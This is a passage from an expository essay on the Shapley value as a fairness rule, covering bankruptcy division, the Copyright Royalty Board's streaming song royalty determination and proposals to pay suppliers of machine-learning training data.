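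With only two creditors, the Shapley value and the Talmudic rule always agree. The choice between the Shapley value and the proportional Shapley value depended on how two people should split a joint gain, but a judgement about pairs is not enough to choose between the Shapley value and the Talmudic rule. One also has to decide how to extend the two-creditor division to three creditors, and both extensions seem natural.

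Proportional division is the only rule that gives creditors the same total whether an estate is paid out all at once or in instalments divided according to the original debts. Thomson credits this result to Youngsub Chun. If a liquidator finds $100 now and another $100 next year, the proportional rule gives the small creditor $16.67 each time, which adds up to the $33.33 they would get from a single payment of $200. The Shapley value gives them $33.33 each time, or $66.67 in total, twice what it would give them from a single payment. If the second instalment is instead divided according to what each creditor is still owed, the Shapley value gives the small creditor $55.56 in total, which is still more than they would get from a single payment. Peyton Young proved in 1988 that a condition of this kind, together with self-duality, is also satisfied only by the proportional rule, according to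 *Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency* (2025).

This is awkward for the Shapley value, because the best fairness argument for linearity was that shares should not depend on how the accounts are divided. The value still formally satisfies linearity, because the game for the whole estate is not the sum of the games for its halves. The middle and large creditors are worth $100 together when the estate is $200 and nothing when it is $100. But a creditor who accepts the fairness argument cares about dollars received, and in those terms the argument favours proportional division. The full version of additivity would add up the debts as well as the estates. Thomson reports a proof that no bankruptcy rule satisfies it, because no creditor may receive a negative amount.

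A uniqueness theorem gives people a reason to adopt a rule only if they already prefer its axioms to the alternatives. Here the competing axioms require that any two creditors lose the same amount when the other is paid off, that every pair of creditors be treated the same way, and that paying out the estate in instalments not change the division. Each is attractive, but no rule can satisfy all three.

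### Why insolvency law counts dollars

Courts mostly use the proportional rule, but only among creditors of equal priority. *Priority and proportionality in bankruptcy* describes real distribution rules as ranking groups of creditors by priority and then dividing each group's money in proportion to its members' claims. Bondholders, for example, come before shareholders. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) also calls the proportional rule the most used in practice.

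Aumann and Maschler explain the appeal of proportional division by saying that it "looks at dollars rather than people". A contract has fixed the size of each claim, and a loan of $300 is hard to distinguish from three loans of $100. If the estate is $100, every lender gets about 17 cents on the dollar under proportional division, whereas the Shapley value gives the small creditor 33 cents and the large one 11. The large creditor could then gain by transferring the loan in equal parts to three friends, who would collect $60 in total. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2003) show that, under mild conditions, the proportional rule is the only one that prevents creditors from gaining by moving claims around in this way. This is a strong practical argument for proportional division in markets where people buy and sell debts.

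The Shapley value also gives proportional division if each dollar of debt counts as a player. The 600 dollars are then interchangeable, so each receives an equal share of the estate, and each lender collects in proportion to the loan. As with landings and types of aircraft, the result depends on who or what counts as a player.

The choice may matter less in large bankruptcies. Thomson cites a result he obtained with Youngsub Chun that the random arrival rule approaches the proportional one as creditors are duplicated and the estate grows to match. Under random arrival, the small creditor gets $33.33 from an estate of $100. With two creditors of each kind and an estate of $200, each small creditor gets $20, close to the proportional $16.67. The Talmudic rule does not converge and would still pay $33.33. Since exact Shapley shares also become very hard to calculate as creditors multiply, as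 Yamazaki and Matsui prove, a liquidator with thousands of claims has little reason to prefer them.

### Contribution as one principle among several

O'Neill's game somewhat weakens the idea that the Shapley value rewards contribution. The creditors are dividing money that somebody else left behind, and they bring to the division only rights they already held. A creditor who joins a coalition adds to its worth only because the coalition no longer has to wait for that creditor to be paid first.

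In a 2003 textbook on fair division, the economist Hervé Moulin treats reward for contribution as one of four principles. The others are compensation for disadvantage, prior rights, and fitness, which means giving a thing to whoever can use it best. Moulin illustrates them with four children who all want the same flute. One has far fewer toys than the others, another cleaned and repaired the flute, the third child's father owns it, and the fourth can play it. The Shapley value could be used to work out how much the repair was worth, but not to decide whether the repairer should come before the player.

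All four principles can apply to an estate. A pensioner may need the money more than a bank does, one lender's loan may have kept the business open for a year, and another lender may be able to run what is left of it. Thomson reports a survey by Kristof Bosmans and Erik Schokkaert in which people tended to favour proportional division when investors shared the remains of a failed firm, and more equal division when retirees shared an underfunded pension. The amounts owed and the amount available can be the same in both cases, so the worth function can be too.

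Peyton Young, whose theorem about marginality is one of the best defences of the Shapley value, similarly argued in a 1994 book on equity that no single formula fits every case. For Young, the weight given to each consideration depends on the goods and on the precedents and beliefs of the people dividing them. One of Young's examples is the points system that the US Army used to decide which soldiers to send home first at the end of the Second World War. Soldiers earned points for months of service, time overseas, combat and having children, and the Army had asked soldiers what should count. Insolvency law makes a comparable compromise when it ranks some unpaid wages ahead of ordinary debts, because workers' need then affects the outcome before the remaining money is divided in proportion to what is owed.

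## Streaming royalties before the US Copyright Royalty Board

US law lets some businesses use copyrighted work without the owner's permission if they pay a fee. The three judges of the Copyright Royalty Board, part of the Library of Congress, set many of these fees and decide who gets the money when the owners cannot agree. For streamed songs, Congress told the judges to choose reasonable rates that would give the owner "a fair return" and the user "a fair income", and that would reflect what each side contributed. Insolvency law gives courts a ranking of claims and a formula for dividing what is left, but Congress gave the judges no way to calculate these rates. Three economists proposed using the Shapley value or something close to it. They accepted the same axioms but reached very different results.

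### The last of the 1999 cable money

Cable companies in the United States pay a statutory fee to retransmit distant television stations, and the owners of the programmes claim shares of the pool. In a determination in the Federal Register (2015), the judges divided the last $827,842 of the 1999 fees between two groups representing religious programmes. Earlier decisions required them to estimate the relative value of the programmes in an imaginary market without the compulsory licence.

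One group proposed dividing the royalties by audience size. The judges considered this less than ideal because a cable company wants subscribers, and two programmes may attract the same ones. If everyone who watches reruns of *Bewitched* also watches *I Dream of Jeannie*, a company that already carries one gains no subscribers by adding the other. The Shapley value is based on marginal contributions, which account for this overlap, so the judges asked the experts whether they had considered it.

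They also gave an example in which a cable company earns $6 with one programme, $5 with another and $12 with both, and neither the company nor the programmes earn anything without the other. The Shapley value gives the first programme $3.33, the second $2.83 and the company $5.83. Only the programme owners can claim from the pool, so they would divide it about 54 to 46.

The judges called the method optimal but could not apply it, because nobody had evidence of what a cable company would have earned with a different set of programmes. Erkan Erdem, an economist testifying for one of the groups, agreed that the method was more precise in theory. The economist Richard Watt, whose article on radio royalties had inspired the judges' example, had already called the lack of data a "particularly pressing problem". The judges instead used ratings as a second-best measure and awarded 71.3 percent to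 one group and 28.7 percent to the other.

They also quoted Hart and Mas-Colell's phrase "the unique efficient solution". A lawyer could easily read "efficient" as a claim that the Shapley value makes good use of resources, but the word refers only to the efficiency axiom.

### Three models of one business

A streaming service needs one licence for a track's recording and another for the song, meaning its words and notes. Record labels negotiate the price of recordings freely, and were getting about 60 percent of the services' revenue. Songs have been subject to a compulsory licence since 1909, when Congress feared a monopoly in piano rolls. The headline rate for songs was 10.5 percent of revenue. Publishers and songwriters wanted it raised, and Amazon, Apple, Google, Pandora and Spotify opposed them. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing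 Phonorecords* (2019) set the rate for 2018 to 2022, in the case known as Phonorecords III.

Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto testified for the publishers. A stream earns nothing without both the song and the recording, so a label and a publisher add the same amount to every coalition, and symmetry gives them equal profits. Their royalties still differ, because labels have higher costs. If a label spends $6 and a publisher $1, for example, a profit of $2 each requires royalties of $8 and $3. Gans used projections by Goldman Sachs to calculate what royalties would give publishers the same profits as labels. On these figures, services should pay $2.50 for recordings for every $1 they pay for songs. At the headline rates, they paid $5.71. Gans called the approach "Shapley-inspired" because it did not estimate what the services should keep.

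Leslie Marx of Duke University, testifying for Spotify, also modelled the services. The amount to be divided was their revenue minus everyone's costs, excluding payments among the parties. Marx estimated those costs at $2.6 billion for owners of recordings and $424 million for owners of songs, by scaling up figures from Warner, which owns both a label and a publisher. One player represented all the interactive streaming services, and another represented alternatives such as satellite radio. A single player owned both the songs and the recordings in the baseline version, while an alternative version gave them separate owners. Marx concluded that services were paying too much and that the song rate should fall. The judges noticed, however, that the experts' models put song royalties at or above the existing 10.5 percent, so the excess appeared to be in the labels' royalties.

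Watt, of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, replied for the publishers. Watt kept song owners and recording owners separate and replaced the single service with several competing ones. Watt also argued that Marx had understated revenue by using Spotify's 2015 accounts and had included costs that did not belong in the model. These changes gave the owners of songs and recordings a larger share, though still less than services were paying.

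None of the three rejected an axiom. In *Written Direct Testimony of Leslie M. Marx, PhD* (2016), Marx listed efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null-player property, and admitted that fairness is "not a uniquely defined concept in economics". Watt agreed that the Shapley value was "a very appropriate methodology" for the statute's fairness requirements.

### Does Spotify count separately?

The judges redacted most of the experts' percentages. A simplified game shows how much the choice of players matters. Suppose a stream needs a song, a recording and one service, that any service can serve every listener, and that there is no other way to sell music. The table shows the Shapley shares of the profit, in percent.

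| Players | Songs | Recordings | All services together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner of both rights, one service | 50 for both | | 50 |
| Two owners, one service | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Two owners, two services | 41.7 | 41.7 | 16.7 |
| Two owners, three services | 45 | 45 | 10 |

The top two rows resemble Marx's two versions without the alternative distributors, and the bottom row resembles Watt's. Every row satisfies all the axioms. The rows with two owners differ because of one assumption, the profit that the owners would make if Spotify did not exist. That profit is zero if there is only one service, and the whole amount if there are three interchangeable services, because listeners would move to another one. Real services are imperfect substitutes, so the true figure is presumably somewhere in between.

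Gans objected that merging the services ignored the competition between them and so inflated their share. Marx replied that this was deliberate, because it gave the services market power to match the concentrated power of the labels and publishers. Marx wanted "a fair outcome in the absence of market power". The judges pointed out that Gans had also merged the buyers in an Australian case, and that Watt had merged radio stations in the article that inspired their cable example. In Phonorecords III, each economist treated the services in a way that favored that economist's client.

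The judges accepted Marx's adjustment as consistent with a traditional Shapley analysis. They suggested that breaking up the labels and publishers would have been more direct but less practical, because having six players instead of four raises the number of arrival orders from 24 to 720. Estimating the worth of 63 coalitions instead of 15 would be harder than averaging the 720 orders, which a computer can do instantly.

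Breaking up the labels might instead have raised their combined share. Gans (2018), in *Getting Pricing Right on Digital Music Copyright*, reports that US regulators reviewing a merger between two labels, Universal and EMI, found that their recordings were complements, not substitutes. If a service needs both of two labels and a song owner, the Shapley value gives each of the four players 25 percent. The labels together get 50 percent, compared with 33.3 percent when they count as one player. Splitting them would reduce their share only if services could manage without one of them.

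### How the judges reached 15.1 percent

The judges did not adopt any of the models in full. They thought Marx's figures understated what the owners should get, so they treated the highest total in Marx's models as a lower limit on combined royalties. They treated Watt's lowest total as an upper limit because Marx had not had a chance to respond to it. They gave no weight to Watt's ratio of recording to song royalties because it differed greatly from Marx's ratio, despite coming from Marx's data, and nobody had adequately explained the difference. They accepted Gans's ratio of 2.5 to 1 but rejected the royalties per stream that Gans had derived from it, partly because those depended on an estimate of the labels' rate that the evidence did not support.

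The judges set the final rate by combining Marx's highest figure for total royalties with Gans's ratio, which gives recordings 2.5 times as much as songs. Songs therefore get the total divided by 3.5. The rate was 15.1 percent of revenue, which implies total royalties of about 53 percent, with about 38 percent for recordings and 47 percent left for the services. This was 44 percent higher than the previous rate of 10.5 percent, and the judges phased in the increase over five years.

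Services also had to calculate a percentage of their payments to the labels, and pay either that amount or the percentage of revenue, whichever was greater. Gans's ratio implies 40 percent of label payments. But the labels were getting about 60 percent of revenue, not 38, so 40 percent of their payments would have been about 24 percent of revenue. The judges therefore reduced the percentage to 26.2, which at the labels' existing prices comes to roughly the same amount as the 15.1 percent of revenue.

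The judges combined Marx's total with Gans's ratio, and the result is not the Shapley value of any game that an expert presented. Marx's total came from a model with one streaming service, while Gans's ratio came from a calculation without services. Gans also set publishers' profits equal to those of the labels, which the judges considered inflated. The ratio should rise as profits fall. For example, if labels have costs of $6 and publishers have costs of $1, equal profits of $2 give a ratio of 2.67 to 1, but equal profits of $1 give 3.5 to 1. The judges applied Gans's ratio to a much lower total, which favoured the publishers.

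The judges justified mixing the models by noting that Marx's own alternative version gave song owners and recording owners equal profits, and that Marx had not challenged the figure of 2.5. The ratio is also the result least affected by the argument over services, because songs and recordings get equal shares in every row of the table with two owners. One of the three judges, David Strickler, dissented.

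### The appeal and the second determination

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews the Board's decisions, ruled on the case in 2020. Lichtman's article for the Cato Institute reports that a unanimous panel found the use of Shapley analysis "well within the Board's discretion". This means the Board may legally use the method, which is a lower standard than showing that it gives the right rate.

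The court sent parts of the determination back, holding that the judges had not given the parties adequate notice of the new rate structure, explained why they rejected an earlier settlement as a benchmark, or identified their authority to change the definition of revenue for bundled services. None of these objections concerned the Shapley value.

The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* (2023) kept the 15.1 percent headline rate, which came from the Shapley models, and its phase-in. It otherwise returned to the rates and structure that the parties had negotiated in their 2012 settlement, with a cap on the percentage tied to the labels' royalties.

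Experts have also used the method for other licences. Robert Willig of Princeton filed a report based on it in 2019, and Watt defended it again in 2021. Lichtman notes that no party meaningfully challenged its relevance, because nearly all had hired an economist who had praised or at least tolerated it.

### Gloves, prices and fair shares

Watt told the judges that the Shapley value reproduces what a free negotiation would yield, and Willig told them that it is suitable for assessing the rates a hypothetical market would produce. Gans uses the value to estimate the result of unregulated negotiations and, in the same paper, also describes it as each party's fair share of the profits.

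Gans illustrates the method with a well-known game in which two people each own a right glove and a third owns a left glove. A pair is worth $1 and a single glove is worth nothing. The left-glove owner adds $1 by arriving second or third, which happens in four of the six arrival orders, so that person's share is two thirds of a dollar. Each right-glove owner adds $1 only by arriving second, after the left-glove owner. This happens in one order, so each gets one sixth of a dollar.

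The core instead gives the whole dollar to the left-glove owner. The left-glove owner and either right-glove owner can make $1 on their own, so they must receive at least $1 between them, which leaves nothing for the other right-glove owner. The same argument applies to both right-glove owners, so neither gets anything.

This is much closer to what most economists would expect in a market, where the two right-glove owners would undercut each other until the price was close to zero. Lichtman adds that only one of them would make a sale, and knows of no market in which the losing seller earns exactly as much as the winning one.

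Gans argues that labels and publishers will not push competing services' earnings down to almost nothing, though he acknowledges that people usually expect this. Rhapsody has less power to demand better terms when its rival Spotify is "waiting in the wings", so labels and publishers gain from keeping both in business. Lichtman calls this a just-so story that could have justified almost any number.

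The number is less arbitrary than that. With only one right glove, the two owners would split the dollar equally. Adding a second right-glove owner raises the left-glove owner's Shapley value by about 17 cents, from 50 to 67, and the new owner also receives about 17 cents. This satisfies Myerson's condition that any two players should gain equally from each other's presence. The condition gives Gans's argument an exact basis in fairness but not in bargaining, because a left-glove owner who wants the best price has no reason to share the gain equally.

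Giving each right-glove owner one sixth is easier to defend as a fair division. They are in identical positions, and chance decides whose glove completes the pair. The core also treats them equally, but it gives nothing to the owner whose glove is used. Someone who thinks scarcity is mostly luck may prefer the Shapley value for this reason, although it still gives the left-glove owner four times as much as either right-glove owner.

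The royalty case suggests that the judges used the Shapley value as a norm. Marx's highest total was about 53 percent of revenue, while the labels' 60 percent and the headline song rate together came to about 70 percent. The judges attributed the gap partly to the labels' market power and did not conclude that the model had failed to predict the market. When a service cannot operate without each of several suppliers, each one can hold out for a high price, and the combined prices can exceed what a monopolist would charge. Watt called removing this threat the "heart and soul" of the Shapley model, which does so by having each supplier arrive last in only some of the orders.

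The comparison is an imperfect test because regulation held down the song rate, which changed what the labels could demand. Still, judges who use the model to correct the market cannot also justify the model by its resemblance to the market, unless they mean a market with its unfair features already removed. Someone then has to decide which features are unfair. Watt removed the threat to hold out and kept the competition between services, while Marx also tried to remove the owners' market power.

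The statute required a reasonable rate and, separately, a fair return, but the judges derived the rate from Shapley models and then found it fair because it was consistent with the same models. A rate derived this way was almost certain to pass the fairness test.

### Painters, decorators and who counts

Lichtman also objects that the results depend too much on who counts as a player. In one example, a painter, a decorator and a furniture maker can together add $120 to the value of an apartment, but they add nothing unless all three take part. Each gets $40. If the job also needs an estate agent, each gets $30. If the painter is also replaced by a lead painter and two assistants, all of them necessary, there are six players and each gets $20.

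Finally, Lichtman supposes that any one of the three painters could do the painting alone, and mistakenly gives shares of $10 for each painter and $30 for each of the others. A painter adds $120 only by arriving after the other three trades and before the other two painters, which happens in 12 of the 720 orders, so each painter gets $2. The three painters get $6 together, and the decorator, furniture maker and estate agent get $38 each. Lichtman's figures are the shares under a two-stage rule, like the one for airlines and their aircraft, in which the trades first split the $120 equally and the painters then divide their $30.

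| Players | All painters together | Each other trade |
|---|---|---|
| Painter, decorator, furniture maker | $40 | $40 |
| The same three and an estate agent | $30 | $30 |
| Three painters, all needed | $60 | $20 |
| Three painters, any one enough | $6 | $38 |

The correction strengthens the objection. The share for painting ranges from $60 to $6 in the last two rows, although the people and the $120 to divide are the same.

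Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. Whether one painter can do the whole job is a fact about painting, and it should affect what painters get for being indispensable. The change from $30 to $60 is worrying because it can come from simply describing one painting firm as three people. Music offers many such choices. A modeller could count a publisher and a songwriter as one player or two, and could treat the singer, musicians and producer as part of the label or leave them out. Honest experts could disagree about these counts, and deliberate splitting raises further problems.

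Lichtman grants that every model depends on its inputs, and thinks the Shapley value can work for a family or a court, where the members are known. The judges' approach partly answers his objection. They compared several sets of players, used the totals as limits, and relied most on the ratio between songs and recordings, which does not depend on how many services there are. But that ratio assumes one player on each side of the copyright. If the songwriter and the publisher were two indispensable players and the label were one, the song side would get twice the label's profit.

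### Incentives to write songs

Lichtman objects that the Shapley value ignores how people will respond to the shares it assigns. This matters for royalties because copyright exists to encourage people to create. A songwriter who dislikes their share of royalties can stop writing, just as a taxi rider who dislikes their share of a fare can choose a restaurant closer to home next time.

Part of Gans's paper addresses this, but with a principle from outside the Shapley value. Suppose a railway charges passengers $10, spends $4 on carrying each one, and must let a rival use its track. If it charges the rival $6 per passenger, it earns the same whoever runs the train, and the rival gains by entering only if it can carry passengers for less than $4 each. By analogy, a royalty should at least replace the income that an owner loses when people stream a song instead of buying it or hearing it on the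 radio. Gans argues that the labels' freely negotiated prices already reflect these losses, and uses the Shapley value to convert them into prices for songs. The judges' doubts about the labels' prices weaken this defence.

A Shapley model can include such losses directly if the worth of each coalition includes the income its members would earn without streaming. Marx did something like this by adding satellite radio and other distributors to the model. Because nobody knew exactly how far streaming replaced them, Marx reported a range of results. Marx also acknowledged in a footnote that the Shapley value leaves out the benefits to listeners and the risks each side takes, and thought both would justify lower royalties.

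The Copyright Royalty Board considered incentives separately, because the statute also told it to make as many works as possible available to the public and to minimize disruption. Witnesses testified that advances for new writers in Nashville had fallen from between $20,000 and $30,000 to a standard $12,000. By some estimates, the number of professional songwriters had fallen by more than three quarters in ten years. The Board called this evidence "largely anecdotal" but found that it pointed strongly towards higher rates. The evidence would have supported almost any increase, so the Board still used the models to set the size of the increase.

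### Only one share of the division

The judges could set the royalty for songs but had no power over what labels charged. Lichtman argues that the publishers' Shapley share is appropriate, if at all, only if the labels and the services also receive theirs.

The model behind the 15.1 percent rate divided revenue very differently from the market. In the model, recordings get about 38 percent of revenue and the services keep 47 percent. If the labels kept charging 60 percent and the services paid 15.1 percent for songs, the services would keep about 25 percent.

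Watt predicted that this would not happen. He argued that the labels could charge so much only because the low song rate had in effect taken the publishers out of the bargaining. If the song rate rose, the labels would have to accept less, and the total would stay almost the same. The majority found this convincing, reasoning that labels could already have put the services out of business but had not, presumably because they needed streaming to survive as sales of discs and downloads fell. Judge Strickler saw no evidence that labels would "docilely accept such a revenue loss" and worried that they might set up or buy their own services.

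The objection holds even if Watt was right. If the total stayed at about 70 percent, the labels would get about 55 percent and the services would keep about 30, compared with 38 and 47 in the model. Publishers would receive the model's share of revenue, but labels would still earn more than the equal profit that symmetry requires. The axioms support the shares as a set, so they do not imply that moving one party to its share makes the division fairer when the others keep whatever they can negotiate.

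## Paying for training data and the argument from agreement

The royalty judges had to imagine a music business without Spotify. A developer who wants to pay the suppliers of training data can, in principle, delete one supplier's data, train the model again and measure how much worse it gets. The counterfactual worths then come from an experiment instead of an expert witness, which should make training data one of the best cases for the Shapley value. Machine-learning researchers have worked on the idea since 2019.

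### Records as players

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, asked how to compensate each of a thousand patients whose medical histories train a model to predict heart disease. Each patient is a player. A coalition's worth is the score, such as the percentage of correct predictions, of a model trained only on its members' records and tested on a separate group of patients. They called the resulting Shapley values *Data Shapley*.

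Nobody can train a model on every subset of a thousand records, so they sampled random orders, added the records one at a time, retrained after each addition and averaged each record's improvement to the score across the orders. Once the score in an order came close to the score on the full data, they counted the remaining records in that order as adding nothing.

Mislabelled examples had some of the lowest Shapley values, and deleting low-value records improved the predictions. When Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 British health centres by their usefulness for predicting colon cancer, Nottingham had a clearly negative value, perhaps because age, the strongest predictor elsewhere, did not distinguish sick from healthy patients there. This result is useful to a researcher cleaning a data set, but a payment scheme based on the same values would charge Nottingham for supplying its data.

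Ghorbani and Zou stated that only the Shapley formula, up to a constant multiple, satisfies the null-player property, symmetry and additivity. But the Banzhaf value also satisfies all three, so the uniqueness claim needs efficiency as well. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the total, and percentage points of accuracy are not a sum of money to divide. Ghorbani and Zou did not propose paying people exactly these values, which they thought were more useful for insight.

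### Royalties for what a model generates

Others have proposed payment. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, start from a single output x, such as a picture that a user has paid for. The worth of a coalition S of copyright owners is

$$v(S)=\log\frac{p_S(x)}{p_\varnothing(x)}$$

Here p_S(x) is the probability that a model trained on the coalition's works would generate x in response to the same prompt, and the denominator is the probability for a model trained only on public-domain material. Each owner's royalty share is their Shapley value divided by the sum of all owners' values, with negative values set to zero.

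To test this, Wang and colleagues trained image models on different combinations of works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The largest share went to the painter whose style a generated picture resembled. In a similar test with text, records of the European Parliament had a negative value for generating a medical abstract.

Wang and colleagues also asked a model trained on the logos of Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google for a Coca-Cola logo. The four owners got nearly equal shares, and the researchers took this as a sign that the method avoids lopsided payments. The result is less reassuring if the owners added almost nothing. Dividing each contribution by the total hides how small the contributions are, so four nearly useless sources would split the royalty as if all were essential.

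Dividing by the sum also makes the royalties fail linearity, as the scaled Banzhaf value does, so the theorem no longer applies to them. Wang and colleagues concede that efficiency loses its meaning for ratios. They use probabilities because nobody knows how much revenue a model trained on only some of the owners' works would have earned.

They suggest calculating the developer's share by adding the developer as a player without whom no coalition is worth anything. If the three partners who earn $90 were data owners, the developer would get $33.33, leaving $16.67 for A, $28.33 for B and $11.67 for C. The developer gets an equal share of every dividend, much as the landlord shares in every crop.

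Retraining large models takes a lot of compute, so the proposals use shortcuts. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* samples 64 random orders and retrains a stand-in for the real model. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025), which speeds up the calculation for ordinary prediction, lists designing a reasonable worth function as a further obstacle for generative AI.

Paying for the pages a model consults while answering a question avoids retraining. *MaxShapley* (2025) suggests using Shapley-style scores to divide a fixed budget, funded by subscriptions or advertising, among the owners of those pages. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) looks for payments close to the core, so that no group of creators gets much less than its work was worth.

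The choice of worth function matters here too. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) breaks AI answers into facts and pieces of commentary, and compares rules for paying the publishers that reported them. If a coalition is credited with a fact whenever any member reported it, the Shapley value splits the payment equally among all the publishers that did. If a coalition is credited only when it includes the first publisher to report the fact, that publisher gets the whole payment. Over 1,974 queries about one heavily covered news story, established outlets with large newsrooms got 42 percent of the money under equal sharing and between 46 and 50 percent when the first to publish was paid. Both rules are Shapley values, so the axioms give no reason to prefer one over the other.

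Few of these schemes operate yet. *Dream machine* (2026), a survey of the creative economy, reports that by mid-2026 the technology for crediting each output to its sources was partly built, but there was no system for handling so many tiny payments. Meanwhile, record labels and publishers have licensed whole catalogues and divided the money through their existing royalty systems.

### What the values measure

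Research from 2026 gives a clearer idea of what a Shapley value for data rewards. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, studied one owner among a growing number I of owners. They proved that the owner's value approaches

$$\frac{n_i\,c_i}{\bar n}\cdot\frac{1}{I}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{I-1}\right)$$

Owner i supplies n_i records, and the average owner supplies n̄. The number c_i measures how far the owner's data differ from the rest of the pool in a direction that improves the score. An owner with many records that resemble everyone else's has a c_i near zero and gets little from this term.

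Because c_i compares each owner with the pool's average, the positive and negative terms cancel out across owners. The formula therefore describes transfers from owners whose data move the model in the wrong direction to owners whose data move it in the right direction. Relative to the average payout, these transfers grow with the logarithm of the number of owners. The proof assumes that a model's score depends smoothly on the mix of data and not on the amount, which is a serious simplification for small data sets.

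A high Shapley value is also an unreliable guide to which data to buy. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, explain why choosing the highest-valued records can give a training set no better than a random one. Two records may have equal values although one helps with cases the model already handles and the other with cases it gets wrong. This weakens the argument that paying by Shapley value directs money to the data a developer should acquire next. The values could still be fair as payments, since a person can deserve credit for data the buyer no longer needs.

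The values also depend on the test data. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) examines how noise in that data, or too few borderline cases, can change the values even when the test and training data come from the same source.

### What training leaves undecided

Diehl and Wilson object that calculating the Shapley value requires far more choices than training a model does. An engineer with 1,000 records has to choose a training method that works on 1,000 records. The Shapley value also requires scores for models trained on three or thirty records, and nothing in the engineer's task determines how to train those models.

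Their example is a company that uses a standard regression with 100 variables to manage its stock, and wants to divide the profit among the suppliers of the 1,000 records. The method has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records. For samples that small, the valuer could use a modified regression or assign the same worth as no data. Neither choice changes the company's actual model. In practice, the valuer may just use the software's default setting. Diehl and Wilson found that a widely used package ignores coalitions of fewer than five records by default, whatever the data.

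The scale of the score is also open to choice. Engineers often judge predictions by the average squared error or by its square root. Both measures rank models in the same order, so the choice between them doesn't affect training, but it does affect the Shapley value, which depends on the size of each improvement.

The relative harm of different errors also matters. A model that screens loan applicants can reject good borrowers or accept bad ones, and people seldom agree on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Diehl and Wilson use a score called *net benefit*, which is the rate of true positives minus the rate of false positives times a weight that the valuer has to choose.

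The three-partner game shows how the first two choices affect the payments. Suppose the worths are now the scores of models trained on data from A, B and C, and there is $90 to divide.

| Worth function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as given | $26.67 | $46.67 | $16.67 |
| Single owners' data deemed worthless | $26.67 | $41.67 | $21.67 |
| Single owners' and pairs' data deemed worthless | $30 | $30 | $30 |
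| Square root of each score, rescaled to 90 | $29.11 | $50.32 | $10.57 |

If the valuer decides that no single owner's data could train a usable model, and so sets every solo score to zero, $5 moves from B to C and the total stays at $90. Each owner's share changes by a third of the gap between the other two owners' average solo score and the owner's own. B scored 20 and the others averaged 5, so B loses $5. C scored 0 and the others averaged 15, so C gains $5. A scored 10 and the others averaged 10, so A's share stays the same.

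Declaring pairs worthless as well produces equal division. A cut-off has a similar effect in large data sets. The value of what the model learns before the cut-off is divided almost equally, because no single record makes much difference to a coalition that has just reached the minimum size.

These small coalitions have a large influence because the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. With a million owners, coalitions of fewer than a thousand account for about half of the sum in brackets in Tamine and colleagues' formula. Much of the difference between two owners' payouts can therefore come from models that nobody would train.

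### Five data sets

Diehl and Wilson measured the effect on five public data sets, three for classification and two for predicting a number, chosen mainly for their medical and social subject matter. They varied one choice at a time. They tried small-coalition cut-offs of up to a tenth of the data. For numerical predictions, they compared squared error with its square root. For classification, they tried 100 settings in which a false positive cancelled out between 1 and 1.5 true positives.

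For each person, they recorded the gap between the highest and lowest payouts across the settings. In the credit data, changing the cut-off could move the median person's payout by about 5 times the average payout, and some people's by up to 15 times. If the average payout were $100, the median person could get about $500 more under the most favorable cut-off than under the least favorable.

Each gap is the difference between one person's values under their best and worst settings, so no single change of setting moves everyone that far. Diehl and Wilson also estimated the values by sampling, and the gap between the highest and lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be larger than the true gap. The models were simple enough to run on a laptop. Even so, a gap of 5 is too large to dismiss as noise without evidence.

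Large negative values probably explain its size. If payouts average 1 and none is negative, no more than a fifth of people can receive 5 or more under any one setting. Replacing negative values with zero, as Wang and colleagues do, would probably narrow the gaps, but the result would no longer be the Shapley value.

Errors did not cancel out within groups. Diehl and Wilson drew 100 random groups, each a tenth of the data set, and a valuer could still raise a group's total by changing the settings. For between 2 and 5 percent of records, the settings also determined whether the record ranked in the bottom tenth, which matters if a developer discards that tenth.

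The Banzhaf value gave much steadier rankings than the Shapley value when the cut-off changed, because it puts little weight on small coalitions, but it was about as unsteady under the other two choices. Leave-one-out ignores small coalitions, so the cut-off does not affect it. Rescaling the score does not change the leave-one-out ranking either, but the leave-one-out payments do not add up to the budget.

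Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, independently found the same sensitivity. They ranked records by Shapley value under two common measures of a classifier, accuracy and the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. They then compared the two rankings on a scale from 1 (identical order) to −1 (reversed order). The rankings scored 0.95 for a breast cancer data set but −0.47 for a credit data set, where nearly three quarters of all pairs of records changed order when the measure changed. The Banzhaf value gave much more consistent rankings than the Shapley value on the credit data, at 0.87, but less consistent ones on another data set, at 0.40 against 0.67. The problem is therefore severe for some data sets and negligible for others, and nobody can tell which without checking.

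### How a valuer can search for a favourable answer

A valuer can favour someone without falsifying anything by choosing, from the defensible worth functions, the one that gives that person the most. Diehl and Wilson show that this search takes only modestly more computation than a single honest valuation.

To compare cut-offs, the valuer keeps the average score of coalitions of each size, with and without the favoured owner. In the three-partner game, coalitions of one, two and three owners that include C average 0, 25 and 90. Groups of zero, one and two owners without C average 0, 15 and 50. C's share is a third of the sum of the differences, (0 + 10 + 40)/3, or $16.67. If the valuer sets the worth of single owners to 0, the 15 becomes 0 and C's share rises to $21.67. If pairs are also set to 0, the only remaining difference is 90, and C's share is $30. The valuer can make all three calculations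 without training another model.

The relative cost of errors is even easier to exploit. Net benefit is a weighted difference of two rates, so by linearity each owner's value is the same weighted difference of two Shapley values. Once the valuer has calculated those two values, they can find the owner's value for any cost, and the most favourable cost always lies at one end of the permitted range. Linearity, which was meant to keep bookkeepers from influencing the shares, here helps a dishonest valuer choose among worth functions.

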